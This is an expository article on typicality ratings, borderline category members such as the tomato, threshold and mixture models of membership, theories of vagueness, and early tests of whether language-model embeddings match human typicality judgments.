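# Typicality and borderline category members as tests of whether language models share human concepts

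## Typicality, category membership and borderline cases

People generally agree that a carrot is a vegetable and an apple is not, but they disagree about the tomato. Psychologists have collected such judgments since the 1970s to study how the mind stores the meaning of everyday words such as *vegetable*, *bird* and *furniture*. Researchers now ask the same questions of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of human-written text. A model that has acquired the human concept of a vegetable should classify all three foods much as people do. It is hard to decide how closely its answers must match people's for the concept to count as shared, mostly because of borderline items like the tomato.

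The tomato is a borderline member of the category "fruit", which means that people disagree about its membership with each other or with their own earlier answers. Botanists class it as a fruit, but Snopes' *Are Tomatoes Fruits or Vegetables?* quotes an encyclopedia's case for calling it a vegetable: cooks seldom put tomatoes in desserts, and the plant is a close relative of the eggplant and the pepper. A person can know all of this and still be unsure whether a tomato is a fruit.

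A penguin is a different matter. It swims and cannot fly, which makes it a poor example of a bird, yet hardly anyone denies that it is one. Psychologists use the word *typicality* for how good an example of a category people judge an item to be, and the penguin has low typicality and secure membership. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, writes the difference down with two measures. Typicality, T, records how representative an item is. Degree of membership, M, runs from 0 for a clear non-member to 1 for a clear member. For the two birds,

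M(robin) = M(penguin) = 1, while T(robin) > T(penguin).

In a category such as *prime number*, M is always 0 or 1. A vague category has no clear boundary, and according to the theory of graded membership, items near its edge belong to it to a degree, so M is between 0 and 1.

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith took the penguin as proof that typicality and membership come from separate psychological processes. Hampton thinks this doesn't follow, because two measures can depend on the same underlying quantity and still have different shapes, just as a teacher can use one exam to give both a pass and a graded mark. As an item's similarity to the category increases, membership (M) may stay at 0, climb through a middle region and then stay at 1, while typicality (T) keeps rising throughout. The fit between M and T is close but imperfect. Hampton's earlier paper, *Similarity-based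 categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, traced some of the exceptions to unfamiliar items and to items whose appearance suggests one category and whose underlying nature suggests another.

People also hesitate when they don't know a fact, and this can look like hesitation over how to classify a tomato. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) distinguished the two in *The Rumsfeld Effect*. They gave 32 students a list of statements, some factual (the Uruguayan flag has red in it) and some about categories (an olive is a fruit), and repeated the test a week later. Half the students could answer only true or false. The other half could also answer "unsure", which the researchers then merged with one of the definite answers so that they could compare the groups fairly. The extra option raised consistency between the two tests from 82% to 90% on factual statements, but made almost no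 difference on category statements (82% without it, 81% with it). Students who were unsure about a fact were mostly still unsure a week later, while those who were unsure about a category statement were still unsure only about half the time. The groups had only 16 students each, but a second experiment on categories alone, with 62 students and 132 items, also found no gain in consistency.

People can reliably report that they do not know a flag, but their sense of which category members are doubtful is less stable. Some philosophers nevertheless treat vagueness as a different kind of ignorance, in which a sharp boundary exists but nobody can find it. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, calls this position controversial because it assumes a fact of the matter about whether, say, a given person is tall. Égré prefers an account that combines open meaning with imperfect knowledge.

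### How psychologists measure typicality

Much of the later work builds on ratings that Eleanor Rosch published in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). She chose ten common categories of concrete things: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. She took 50 to 60 items for each from an older study in which people had named the members that came to mind. The final sample of 209 students rated every item from 1 to 7, where 1 meant a very good example, 4 a moderate fit, and 7 a very poor fit or not a member at all. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very doggy dog and a Pekinese is less so, even if you would rather own the Pekinese.

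Rosch randomly split the students into two halves, and the halves' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher in every category (a perfect correlation is 1). The students agreed most about the best examples. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of them gave the top item the best rating, 1.

Those correlations describe averages over large groups, however, and an average can be very stable while the individuals behind it disagree. The norms (published average ratings that serve as a human standard) of Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, make this visible, because they include the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual ratings scatter. Fifty Californian students rated each item on the same 7-point scale. As vegetables, the carrot averaged 1.60, and beets, squash and tomato all averaged exactly 3.28. But the standard deviation was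 1.53 for beets, 1.77 for squash and 2.30 for the tomato, the widest in the list. The likely reading is that most raters found beets a middling vegetable, while some thought the tomato a good one and others thought it hardly a vegetable at all. (As a fruit it did worse, at 5.28, against 1.18 for the apple.)

A poor rating does not place an item outside its category. In Rosch's ratings, the chicken averaged 4.32 as a bird, a worse score than the tomato's as a vegetable, though a chicken is plainly a bird. Errors also affected the ratings. The list of countries included Africa, whose ratings varied more than the tomato's. And because a 7 on Rosch's scale covers both bad members and non-members, her ratings cannot show where people stop counting items as members. To find that point, a researcher has to ask a yes-or-no question about membership and record the membership proportion, the share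 of people who answer yes.

Two different samples of people also agree less closely than two halves of one sample. Uyeda and Mandler's average ratings correlated with Rosch's at .887 across the ten categories they had in common, but at only .713 for birds. In *THINGSplus*, Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023) collected typicality ratings for 53 categories of objects. Their ratings were very consistent internally (.97), but correlated with three outside sets at .72, .74 and .88. It would be unreasonable to expect a model to match one set of norms more closely than a new sample of people would.

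Typicality ratings predict other behaviour. Rosch had already found that they predict how fast people confirm sentences such as "a robin is a bird". They also predict recall of word lists. People asked to list the members of a category tend to produce the typical ones first, and Uyeda and Mandler note that this holds even among items with which people have equal experience. The relation to production is loose, though. Across the 28 categories, the correlation between an item's typicality and how often people produce it averaged .546, ranging from .064 for toys to .869 for countries. The correlation between typicality and the word's frequency in print averaged only .199. This is relevant to systems trained on text because it suggests that typicality isn't just word frequency, but Uyeda and Mandler warn that their word counts combined different senses, such as *orange* the fruit and *orange*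 the colour.

Typicality also affects how far people generalize. They extend a new fact to the rest of a category more readily from a typical member than from an atypical one, and they trust a generalization less when it is applied to unusual cases. Hampton (2015), in *Categories, Prototypes and Exemplars*, describes a study in which people thought it more likely that all sofas have backrests than that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do. This is a logical error, because uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas, so the second claim must be true if the first is.

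### Definitions, prototypes and exemplars

Rosch was arguing against the classical view of concepts, which holds that a category word is defined by a set of features that every member has and nothing else has in full. On this view, all members belong equally and the category has a sharp boundary. Someone unsure whether a tomato is a fruit must lack either the definition or a fact about tomatoes. If two people know all the facts and still disagree, they must be using different definitions.

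On the prototype view, people represent a category by a summary of its most common and characteristic properties, none of which is required for membership. An item belongs if it resembles the summary closely enough. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found support for this view when they asked people to list the attributes of category members. The items that others had rated most typical shared the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with neighbouring categories. Prototype theorists also expect borderline cases, on which people disagree and one person's answer may change from day to day.

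Exemplar theorists hold that people store the particular instances they have met, rather than a summary of the category, and judge a new item by its similarity to those instances. A category can then have several centres. Hampton gives the example of spoons, where small metal ones and large wooden ones are typical, while small wooden ones and large metal ones are less so. A single average spoon would not capture this pattern. The category's border can also be irregular, and where it falls presumably depends on which instances a person has met.

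A typicality gradient, the ordering of a category's items from most to least typical, does not alone decide between these theories. *What some concepts might not be* applied the prototype theorists' methods to concepts with clear definitions and still found graded responses to their members. Graded ratings are therefore compatible with all-or-nothing membership. Conversely, Hampton points out that people may well represent birds by a prototype even though the category has no borderline members, because the creatures that once stood between birds and other animals are extinct. Where borderline items do exist, people's judgments about them are better evidence. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found that people often change their answers about whether items of intermediate typicality belong to a category, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed private definition.

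### What it would take for a model to share a concept

The claim that a model shares the human concept of a vegetable might mean only that the model has the same clear members, the items that nearly everyone places in the category. It might mean that the model also has the same typicality gradient. Or it might mean that the model's answers or estimates split on the same contested cases as people's judgments, in similar proportions. The difference matters for ideas such as the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learning systems arrive at the same concepts, because evidence for a weak version of the claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for a strong one.

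Agreement on clear members is weak evidence of shared criteria, since quite different criteria can produce it. A person's criteria are the properties they consider in judging how well something fits a category, and the weight they give to each. Suppose one person defines a vegetable as any plant food that belongs in the savoury part of a meal, and another as any edible root, leaf or stem. Both accept carrots and spinach and reject apples, so asking them only about clear cases like these would not reveal that they mean different things by the word. They disagree about the tomato, which is a vegetable only by the first definition, and rhubarb, which is one only by the second.

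A shared typicality gradient is less likely to arise by accident, because the criteria have to put the items in the same order. But people can agree on the order and still disagree about where the category ends. Two people might both rank carrot, potato, tomato and rice from most to least typical vegetable, while one counts only the carrot and potato as vegetables and the other counts all four.

To match people on contested cases, a model has to get both the criteria and the threshold nearly right, where the threshold is the degree of fit above which a person answers yes. It also has to reproduce the variation between people, since individuals, as Égré notes, differ in both. If 50 people in 100 accept the tomato and 20 accept rice, a model that always answers yes to both matches neither proportion, even if each answer looks sensible alone. Agreement on contested cases is therefore the strictest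 of the claims, but it doesn't guarantee all the others. Nearly everyone agrees that robins and penguins are birds, so a model could reproduce every membership proportion and still rate the penguin as the more typical bird.

Researchers have several ways to get a number from a language model that they can compare with human judgments. A model assigns a probability to each word (or fragment of a word) that could continue a text, so researchers can give it "A penguin is a" and read off the probability of *bird*. The model also represents a word or passage internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers can measure how close the embeddings for *penguin* and *bird* are. The most direct method is to give the model the same question that human participants answered and record the rating it writes, which is called a prompted rating.

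Comparisons with people then usually come down to a correlation. For human ratings x and model scores y on the same items, with means x̄ and ȳ, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the items' ranks, so only their order counts. Ranks can exaggerate trivial differences, which is why Uyeda and Mandler found lower agreement between halves of their sample by Spearman (.895 on average) than by Pearson (.980). Because 1 means most typical on Rosch's scale, good agreement with a measure on which higher means more typical gives a negative correlation unless the researcher reverses one of them.

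A model's ratings can have high Spearman and Pearson correlations with people's ratings even if the model puts the category border in the wrong place. Uyeda and Mandler's students, for whom lower ratings meant more typical, gave the carrot 1.60, lettuce 2.16, the potato 3.06, the tomato 3.28 and rice 5.34. If a model rated the same foods 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 7.0, the Spearman correlation would be 1, because the order is the same, and the Pearson correlation would be about .90. Yet the model would be treating the tomato as almost as good a vegetable as the carrot. Adding a constant to all of the model's ratings would leave both correlations unchanged, even if it moved half the foods past the point at which people start to say that a food is not a vegetable.

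## Why people disagree about borderline members

Two people may disagree about whether a tomato is a vegetable because one requires more of the same qualities than the other. They may also be looking for different qualities, if one is thinking about cooking and the other about botany. Or neither may have a settled view, and each might answer differently next month. Any of these can produce the same proportion of people who call a tomato a vegetable, so a language model could match that proportion without judging membership the way people do.

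Borderline items are common in everyday categories. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1979 study in which Hampton found many items that people only just accepted or only just rejected. Sinks were just accepted as kitchen utensils, and sponges were just rejected. Seaweed was just accepted as a vegetable, while the tomato and the gourd were just rejected. The judgments showed no gap between members and non-members.

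### Asking the same question twice

McCloskey and Glucksberg gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as *apple* and *fruit*, drawn from 18 categories that included fish, furniture, sciences and weather phenomena. The students answered yes or no to each pair, then answered all 540 again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, from 1 to 10 (most typical). Using separate groups meant that rating typicality could not influence the yes-or-no answers.

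The researchers sorted the pairs into nine bands of typicality, from 1.00–1.99 up to 9.00–10.00. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers at both ends of the scale, for example that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They often disagreed and changed their minds about items in the middle, such as bookends. Students changed their answers 22% of the time on items of intermediate typicality, but less than 3% of the time on the best examples and the clear non-members, according to the psychologist Gregory Murphy's *The Big Book of Concepts* (2002), as quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*. Murphy concludes that the changes reflect real uncertainty about borderline items, since careless answering would have produced changes across the whole scale.

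Agreement can fall steeply as typicality falls. In one category in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, only 2 or 3% of students' answers went against the majority for each of the three items with typicality above 9. For four items between 6.4 and 7, 30 to 47% did.

Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) found, in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, that 17% of answers over the whole experiment went against the majority and that students changed 12% of their answers. If all the students had been equally undecided about an item, each answer would have been like a fresh toss of the same weighted coin. When a share q of the answers goes against the majority, two tosses differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least q because q is at most one half. The students would therefore have changed at least 17% of their answers. They changed fewer, so some of the disagreement must have come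 from lasting differences between people. Not all of it came from fixed opinions, though, because then nobody would have changed an answer.

Hampton reaches the same conclusion with an example in which 60% of a sample say chess is a sport. Each person might have a 60% chance of saying yes, or 60% of them might be firmly convinced that it is. Hampton thinks a mixture of the two is most likely, and warns against treating the figure as proof that chess is a sport to degree 0.6.

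### The threshold model

Hampton's view that typicality and membership depend on the same underlying fit can explain these patterns if the threshold varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next. Call the item's fit x, and suppose that thresholds follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean c and standard deviation s. The membership proportion is then the share of thresholds that lie below x:

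P(yes) = Φ((x − c)/s).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point.

If c = 5 and s = 1 for vegetables (both values are invented), lettuce, with a fit of 9, is four standard deviations above the average threshold, and Φ(4) is nearly 100%. The tomato, with a fit of 5.2, gets Φ(0.2), or 58%, and the apple, with a fit of 2, gets Φ(−3), or about 0.1%. Raising the fit of all three by half a point increases the tomato's figure to 76% and the apple's to only 0.6%, while lettuce stays near 100%. Small differences in fit therefore have a large effect only near the average threshold.

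The spread s determines how many items people disagree about. When s is 1, proportions lie between 5% and 95% for any item with a fit between about 3.4 and 6.6. When s is 2, this range is about 1.7 to 8.3, most of a 10-point scale. Two groups can therefore have the same average threshold even though people in one group disagree with each other about far more items.

In the formula, Φ never quite reaches 0 or 1. If the proportion is also the degree of membership, then a mountain is furniture to a tiny degree, because it is at least a physical object. Hampton thinks most people would reject this, and offers an alternative curve that flattens out at exactly 0 and 1. The two curves are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with the usual samples of 20 or 30 people.

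### How well the model fits

In 1998, Hampton tested the threshold model on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. They had published figures for 492 of their pairs. They excluded any pair if at least one of ten other students thought that only some instances of the item belonged to the category. Hampton dropped one category that had too few items left, which gave 482 items in 17 categories.

Average typicality and the proportion of yes answers correlated at .89. The students had rated typicality one category at a time, however, so a 6 for a bird might not mean the same as a 6 for a disease. Hampton corrected for this and rescaled the proportions so that a cumulative normal curve would become a straight line. The correlation rose to .927, which means that typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in membership answers. The fitted line was

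z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality,

where z corresponds to (x − c)/s in the threshold formula. This puts the average threshold at about 5.1 (2.91 divided by 0.57) and the spread at about 1.75 (1 divided by 0.57). Thresholds in the real data were thus more scattered than in the vegetable example, and an item needed a typicality of about 8 before the model predicted that 95% of people would accept it.

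Obvious non-members, such as a car as an animal or a bee as a bird, make a high correlation easy to obtain. Hampton therefore repeated the analysis with only the 324 contested items, those accepted in between 5% and 95% of answers. The correlation was still .85, though this leaves more than a quarter of the variation among these items unexplained. It was .98 for birds but only .68 for fish and for animals. Items in the fish category with typicality ratings between 5 and 6 had membership proportions anywhere from 20% to 90%.

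A more typical item is sometimes less likely to be judged a member, which should not happen if fit alone decided both typicality and membership. In the category whose minority answers appear above, a slight majority rejected an item with a typicality of 8.04, while 87% of answers accepted one with a typicality of 7.33. Across all 17 categories, 36 items lay far from the curve. Hampton proposed several reasons, which the table pairs with some of the items.

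| Possible reason | More yes answers than predicted | Fewer yes answers than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know the item well, which lowers its typicality | Sea anemone (animal), lamprey (fish), sampan (ship) | |
| The item belongs technically but does not look the part | Tomato and olive (fruit), sponge and yeast (animal) | |
| The item looks the part but does not belong technically | | Whale, porpoise and seal (fish) |
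| The item has a better home in a rival category | | Stove and refrigerator (furniture), bracelet (clothing) |
| The item is closely associated with the category but is the wrong sort of thing | | Orange juice (fruit), fever (disease), autumn (weather phenomenon) |

Twenty students at the University of Chicago then answered several more questions about the same items, including whether they knew each item and whether it was a member only technically speaking. Their answers supported the explanation based on loose association, as well as the effects of unfamiliarity and misleading appearance mentioned earlier.

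Other psychologists have concluded from such exceptions that similarity does not decide membership at all. Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object whose diameter was halfway between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. Over a set of such pairs, 63% put the object in the more variable category (here, pizza), but 69% judged it more similar to the less variable one (the quarter). Hampton replies that the similarity threshold for membership may be higher for quarters than for pizzas. An object could then be more similar to a quarter than to a pizza but only similar enough to count as a pizza.

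That reply does not work for another of Rips's experiments, in which a birdlike creature turns into an insectlike one. When hazardous chemicals had caused the change, people judged the creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of growing up, they judged the young creature more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Hampton points to weaknesses in the method, including poor agreement among participants, but accepts that such stories may break the usual link between similarity and category judgments. The threshold model is best supported for questions about familiar things, when people are not trying to work out a hidden history.

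### Stating the purpose of a classification

The question "Is a television furniture?" may be hard to answer because it doesn't specify a purpose. Someone designing the look of a living room might say yes, while someone working out how many electrical outlets the room needs might say no. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued that much apparent vagueness arises because people supply different contexts for themselves, and each context brings its own well-defined concept. If so, people should disagree less when they know the purpose of the classification.

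Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested this on 60 Chicago students, who classified 24 items in each of eight categories twice, three to four weeks apart. A third received no context. Another third read that the classification had a technical or legal purpose, such as tax rules for furniture or a government agency's monitoring of fish. The rest read that it had a practical purpose, such as arranging a mail-order catalogue so that customers would find fruits and vegetables where they expected them. The researchers predicted that either purpose would reduce disagreement and changes of mind, and that the technical purposes would also make people draw the categories more narrowly and rely less on similarity.

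Disagreement, consistency, the breadth of the categories and the correlation with typicality were generally much the same whether the purpose was technical or practical. Only one version of the instructions, which implied a particular situation as well as a purpose, significantly changed the answers. In further experiments, participants talked their way through the task, but this did not strengthen the effect of context.

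With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Context can matter in other circumstances. In an unpublished study by Braisby and Franks, people who took a sculptor's point of view gave more weight to appearance than people who took a biologist's, which affected whether they would use the word *egg* for an Easter egg or a scrambled egg. But a sentence or two about purpose does not seem to remove the disagreement over ordinary borderline items. This suggests that membership proportions are not very sensitive to how the question is introduced, which makes them more useful as a human standard.

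### Disagreement over criteria

The threshold formula assumes that an item has the same fit for everyone. But half of people might judge the tomato by its culinary use, which gives it a fit of 8 as a vegetable, and the other half by botany, which gives it a fit of 3. With c still at 5 and s at 1, 99.9% of the first half (Φ(3)) and 2.3% of the second half (Φ(−2)) would say yes. Overall, 51% would say yes, close to the 58% in the earlier example, even though almost everyone would be sure of their answer.

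If thresholds shifted at random between sessions, a retest would distinguish these two examples. About 49% of people would change their answers in the example with a single fit of 5.2, but only about 2% would in the example with two sets of criteria, provided that each person kept the same criteria. The average fit in the second example is also misleading, because it is 5.5, for which the single-threshold formula predicts 69% instead of 51%. When people use different criteria for a category, their combined answers can therefore depart from the curve even if each person's answers follow it perfectly.

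People disagree about which criteria matter when an item's origin conflicts with its appearance. In a 1995 experiment, Hampton described an animal that had two zebra parents but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the participants said that it was really a zebra. A similar proportion counted a fruit as an orange when it had grown on an orange tree but looked and tasted like a lemon.

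Outside such stories, researchers rarely know which criteria a person is using. A retest alone will not tell them, because people with firm but different thresholds would also repeat their answers. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, therefore look at which items each person accepts together. People who differ only in their thresholds accept more or fewer items from the same ordered list, while people with different criteria order the list differently. For example, if everyone judges sports by physical effort, hiking qualifies more easily than darts. A strict person rejects both, a lenient person accepts both, and someone in between accepts only hiking. Apart from the occasional slip, nobody should accept darts and reject hiking. If many people do, they are probably judging by something else, such as rules or competition.

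Their mixture model, a statistical model for finding subgroups that nobody has labelled in advance, makes this idea precise. The probability that person p, who belongs to group g, accepts item i is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_g(β_ig − θ_p)]).

The term β_ig is how well the item fits the group's criteria, θ_p is the person's threshold, and α_g determines how steeply the probability rises as fit passes the threshold. The curve is almost the same shape as Φ. The important change is that each group has its own list of fits, which its members share, so people within a group differ only in their thresholds.

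Suppose one group cares about effort, so that hiking has a fit of 1 and darts a fit of 0, and another cares about rules, so that the values are reversed. If everyone has a threshold of 0.5 and α is 2, the first group accepts hiking 73% of the time and darts 27% of the time, and the second group does the opposite. A researcher who pooled answers from equally large groups would find an even split on both activities and might conclude that people are simply unsure about them.

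Verheyen and Storms applied the model to 250 first-year psychology students in Leuven, Belgium, who had classified 24 items in each of eight categories. They estimated the groups, fits and thresholds together from the yes-or-no answers, and compared versions of the model with one to five groups. According to a later count by Verheyen and colleagues, the students differed in criteria in five of the eight categories, so differences in threshold could not explain all the disagreement. In a second study, Verheyen and Storms found that the groups emphasized different attributes of the category members, which makes it less likely that the groups were a statistical artefact. The students differed in criteria even though they were similar in age and took the same course.

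### Changes within one person

Psychologists had generally assumed that different people might use different criteria, but that when one person's answer changes over time, only their threshold has moved. Verheyen and colleagues tested this with 60 Leuven students, who judged 132 item-category pairs in two sessions about a month apart. The pairs came from three ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools) and three that people construct for a purpose (things to save from a burning house, ways to get from Brussels to London, and hunting weapons).

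The students changed 16% of their answers in the ordinary categories and 19% in the constructed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only eight of the 132 items got the same answer from every student in both sessions, and all eight were clear members: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axe, hammer and, in the burning-house category, people. No student was fully consistent about tools.

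The researchers then added answers from about 250 earlier participants and fitted the mixture model, treating each student's two sessions as if they came from different people. For at least one of the six categories, the model put 73% of the students in a different group in the second session than in the first. For example, a student might have used a zoologist's idea of a fish in the first session and a fishmonger's in the second.

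The 73% makes such switches sound more common than they were, because each student had six opportunities to switch. Students switched in 67 of the 360 combinations of student and category, or about 19%. In roughly four out of five cases in which a student changed at least one answer within a category, the student stayed in the same group, so the cause must have been a shift in threshold or some momentary influence. Verheyen and colleagues had also chosen categories in which they already knew people's criteria differed, and they say their figures probably overstate how common switches are in general. Some switches may be errors in assigning students to groups, although the model usually placed the switchers in their two groups with good confidence.

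These retests also suggest what would count as close agreement between a language model and a person. A model that matched a student's first answers on 84% of the questions about fish, sports and tools would agree with those answers as often as the student did a month later.

### Older and younger adults

Some differences in threshold and criteria are systematic. In *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019) analysed answers from 1,868 adults in Flanders, who judged Dutch translations of the 24 items in each of the eight categories that Hampton, Dubois and Yeh had used. They compared people aged 62 or over with younger adults, separately for men and women. Because the younger women had more education on average, the researchers repeated the comparison with a sample of women matched for education.

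Older adults tended to have lower thresholds, so they accepted more items. Their estimated threshold was lower in 19 of 24 comparisons, although the two analyses of women are not independent because they used many of the same people. The difference was reliable in all three analyses only for fish and vegetables. Among women matched for education, the average threshold for vegetables was 0.45 lower in the older group. In the researchers' model, this difference means that if a typical younger woman accepts an item half the time, a typical older woman would accept it about 61% of the time.

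The age groups also differed on particular items by more than a difference in threshold could explain. In the matched sample, older women were more likely to call scorpions, lice, spiders and mites insects, while younger women were more likely to accept worms and maggots. On average, about three of the 24 items in a category showed such a difference, compared with almost none when the researchers assigned people to groups at random in simulations. Yet the items' estimated fits correlated above .99 between younger and older adults in every category, so the two groups ordered the items almost identically.

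The survey tested everyone only once, so it cannot show whether people become more lenient as they age or whether these generations learned the words differently. People with more education also seem to apply the words for tools and fruit more strictly, since reliable age differences among women for these categories disappeared in the matched sample. A membership proportion therefore depends partly on who was in the sample, and a language model that disagrees with American students might agree better with Belgian pensioners.

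### Is there a hidden border?

Explaining why 58% of people accept the tomato does not settle whether they are right. The philosophical problem is clearest for a word like *tall*. A man one metre tall is not tall. If a man is not tall, then surely a man a tenth of a millimetre taller is not tall either. Repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that no man is tall. Something must be wrong with the argument, but each step seems plausible.

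Philosophers who believe in a sharp but unknowable border (the epistemic view of vagueness) reply that one of the steps is false. Their view is attractive because it leaves ordinary logic intact. On this view, the tomato either is a vegetable or is not, and one side of the dispute is mistaken. But it is hard to explain what could have fixed the border. English speakers never agreed on one, and their usage seems far too variable to pick out a height to the nearest tenth of a millimetre.

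On the graded view, each step in the argument is very nearly true, and the small shortfalls add up. This fits the intuition that "he is tall" becomes gradually truer as a man's height increases. But the best-known form of this view, Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic, has a logical problem. In that system a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, and "A and B" is as true as the less true of its two parts. If the tomato is a fruit to degree 0.5, then it is also not a fruit to degree 0.5, and "the tomato is a fruit and is not a fruit" comes out half true instead of false. Hampton suggests several ways to resolve this. People may reject such a sentence for its form alone, without considering what they know about fruit, or they may find a sensible reading on which it is not simply false.

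The linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee tried to keep degrees of membership without this consequence by considering every reasonable way of making a word precise. Wherever the border of *fruit* is drawn, the tomato falls on one side or the other, so the contradiction is always false. The tomato's degree of membership is the share of these borders that include it. Similarly, if the doubtful region for *tall* runs from 170 to 180 centimetres, a man of 172 is tall to degree 0.2. Hampton objects that this works for height because men can be ranked by measuring them. No such measurement ranks tomatoes above pumpkins as fruit, so the account has to rank them by similarity, which it was meant to do without.

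Membership proportions cannot show whether people have different thresholds or are guessing at one hidden border. Suppose vegetables have a sharp border at a fit of exactly 5 and the tomato's true fit is 5.2, so it is a vegetable. If people misjudge its fit by random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the proportion who say yes is Φ((5.2 − 5)/1), or 58%, exactly as in the threshold model. The 42% who say no are wrong if there is a hidden border, but need not be if people have different thresholds. Retests do not help either, since guesses can vary from month to month just as thresholds can.

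Differences in criteria are harder for the epistemic view to explain, because random errors about a single border would not produce groups that rank the items differently. Defenders of the view could still say that one group has the wrong criteria, or that the groups use the word in different senses, each with its own hidden border. Verheyen and colleagues take the more common approach and treat such disagreements as faultless, meaning that people can use the word differently and be equally competent.

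Experiments can at least show whether ordinary people believe categories have hidden borders. In *Concepts and Natural Language*, Hampton describes one by Zachary Estes, who asked people whether items were full members, partial members or non-members of a category, and how confident they were. Someone who thinks a tomato is partly a fruit can be confident in that answer, but someone who thinks it must either be a fruit or not will be unsure which. People chose "partial" more often, and were more confident, for artefacts such as furniture and weapons than for biological kinds. Within each domain, however, the items with the most "partial" answers also had the lowest confidence, so people do not clearly separate partial membership from uncertainty about membership.

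Charles Kalish asked whether, when two people disagree about what kind of thing they are looking at, at least one of them must be wrong. People were more likely to say that a fact settles the matter for an animal than for an artefact, but a substantial minority thought even biological classification could be a matter of opinion. Braisby tested whether people would defer to experts about genetically modified foods. About 75% of answers followed the biologists' opinion on whether, for instance, a modified salmon was still salmon; 50% would have meant the opinion had no effect. The figure fell to 63% when the new genes came from an unrelated kind of animal or plant. Other shoppers' opinions also had some influence, with about 60% of answers following them.

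Many people thus treat the names of natural kinds roughly as the epistemic view does, as words with borders that a specialist might know better than they do. This gives the view more support for *gold* or *salmon* than for *furniture*, because no specialist can discover what furniture really is, but it doesn't prove that the borders exist. Hampton describes the meaning of words like *furniture* as a balance among speakers, who keep adjusting their usage to one another. They have to stay flexible to do this, which Hampton thinks is one reason the same person may call a rug furniture one month and not the next.

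## Typicality in the internal representations of language models

People's typicality ratings predict most of their yes-or-no answers about category membership, so a natural first test of a language model is whether it contains a similar typicality gradient. Researchers have often looked for one in the model's embeddings. Scores extracted from embeddings agree less with people's ratings than the ratings a model gives when prompted, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers extract the scores.

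### From two vectors to a typicality score

The usual method compares the embedding of each item with the embedding of the category word. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors (lists of numbers) a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The method assumes that a typical bird's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for *bird*.

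Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. *Bird* is (3, 4), *robin* is (4, 3), *penguin* is (12, 5) and *chicken* is (5, 0). The cosine between *bird* and *robin* is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.86 for *penguin* and 0.60 for *chicken*.

Now suppose that people rate the robin 6.8, the chicken 3.7 and the penguin 3.5, on a scale where 7 is most typical. They put the chicken second and the penguin third, while the model does the reverse. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation simplifies to

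ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here d is 0 for the robin and 1 for each of the others, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A single swap has halved the score, which is why a serious test needs many more than three items.

### Word counts, word vectors and BERT

Connell and Ramscar (2001), in *Using Distributional Measures to Model Typicality in Categorization*, modeled typicality with latent semantic analysis, which turns counts of how often words occur together into vectors. They built the vectors from texts meant to represent what students read up to their first year of college. Across 193 items from three older psychology studies, scores computed from the vectors had a Spearman correlation of .515 with people's typicality ratings.

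The results varied widely between categories and even between sets of ratings for the same category. The correlation for fruit was .886 with one study's ratings and .157 with another's. For flowers it was −.499, so the model tended to rank them in the opposite order from people. Each category had only 5 to 20 items, so one odd item could change the correlation a lot.

Connell and Ramscar argued that in three of four categories, the model matched one group of people about as well as a second group did, which is a generous reading of the results. For fruit, the model's correlation with the first group was .886, compared with .943 between the two groups. For vehicles, the model matched the first group better than the second group did only after the researchers dropped skis from the list. For vegetables, the model's correlation was .371 and the second group's was .886.

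Connell and Ramscar also tested typicality in context. In a sentence about a girl pleading with her father to let her ride "the animal", some animals fit better than others. The model sorted 70 items into good and bad fits for seven such sentences, and people's ratings agreed on 62 of the items. These results led Connell and Ramscar to ask whether typicality ratings reflect the structure of people's concepts or only patterns in the language they encounter. If the ratings reflect only those patterns, a model trained on text could match them without having anything like a human concept.

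Newer word vectors, such as those from word2vec, did not do much better. These systems learn a vector for each word by predicting a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. In 2019 Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman tested such vectors in seven experiments on Dutch and English categories. The vectors agreed modestly with typicality ratings, and an older method based on word counts did better.

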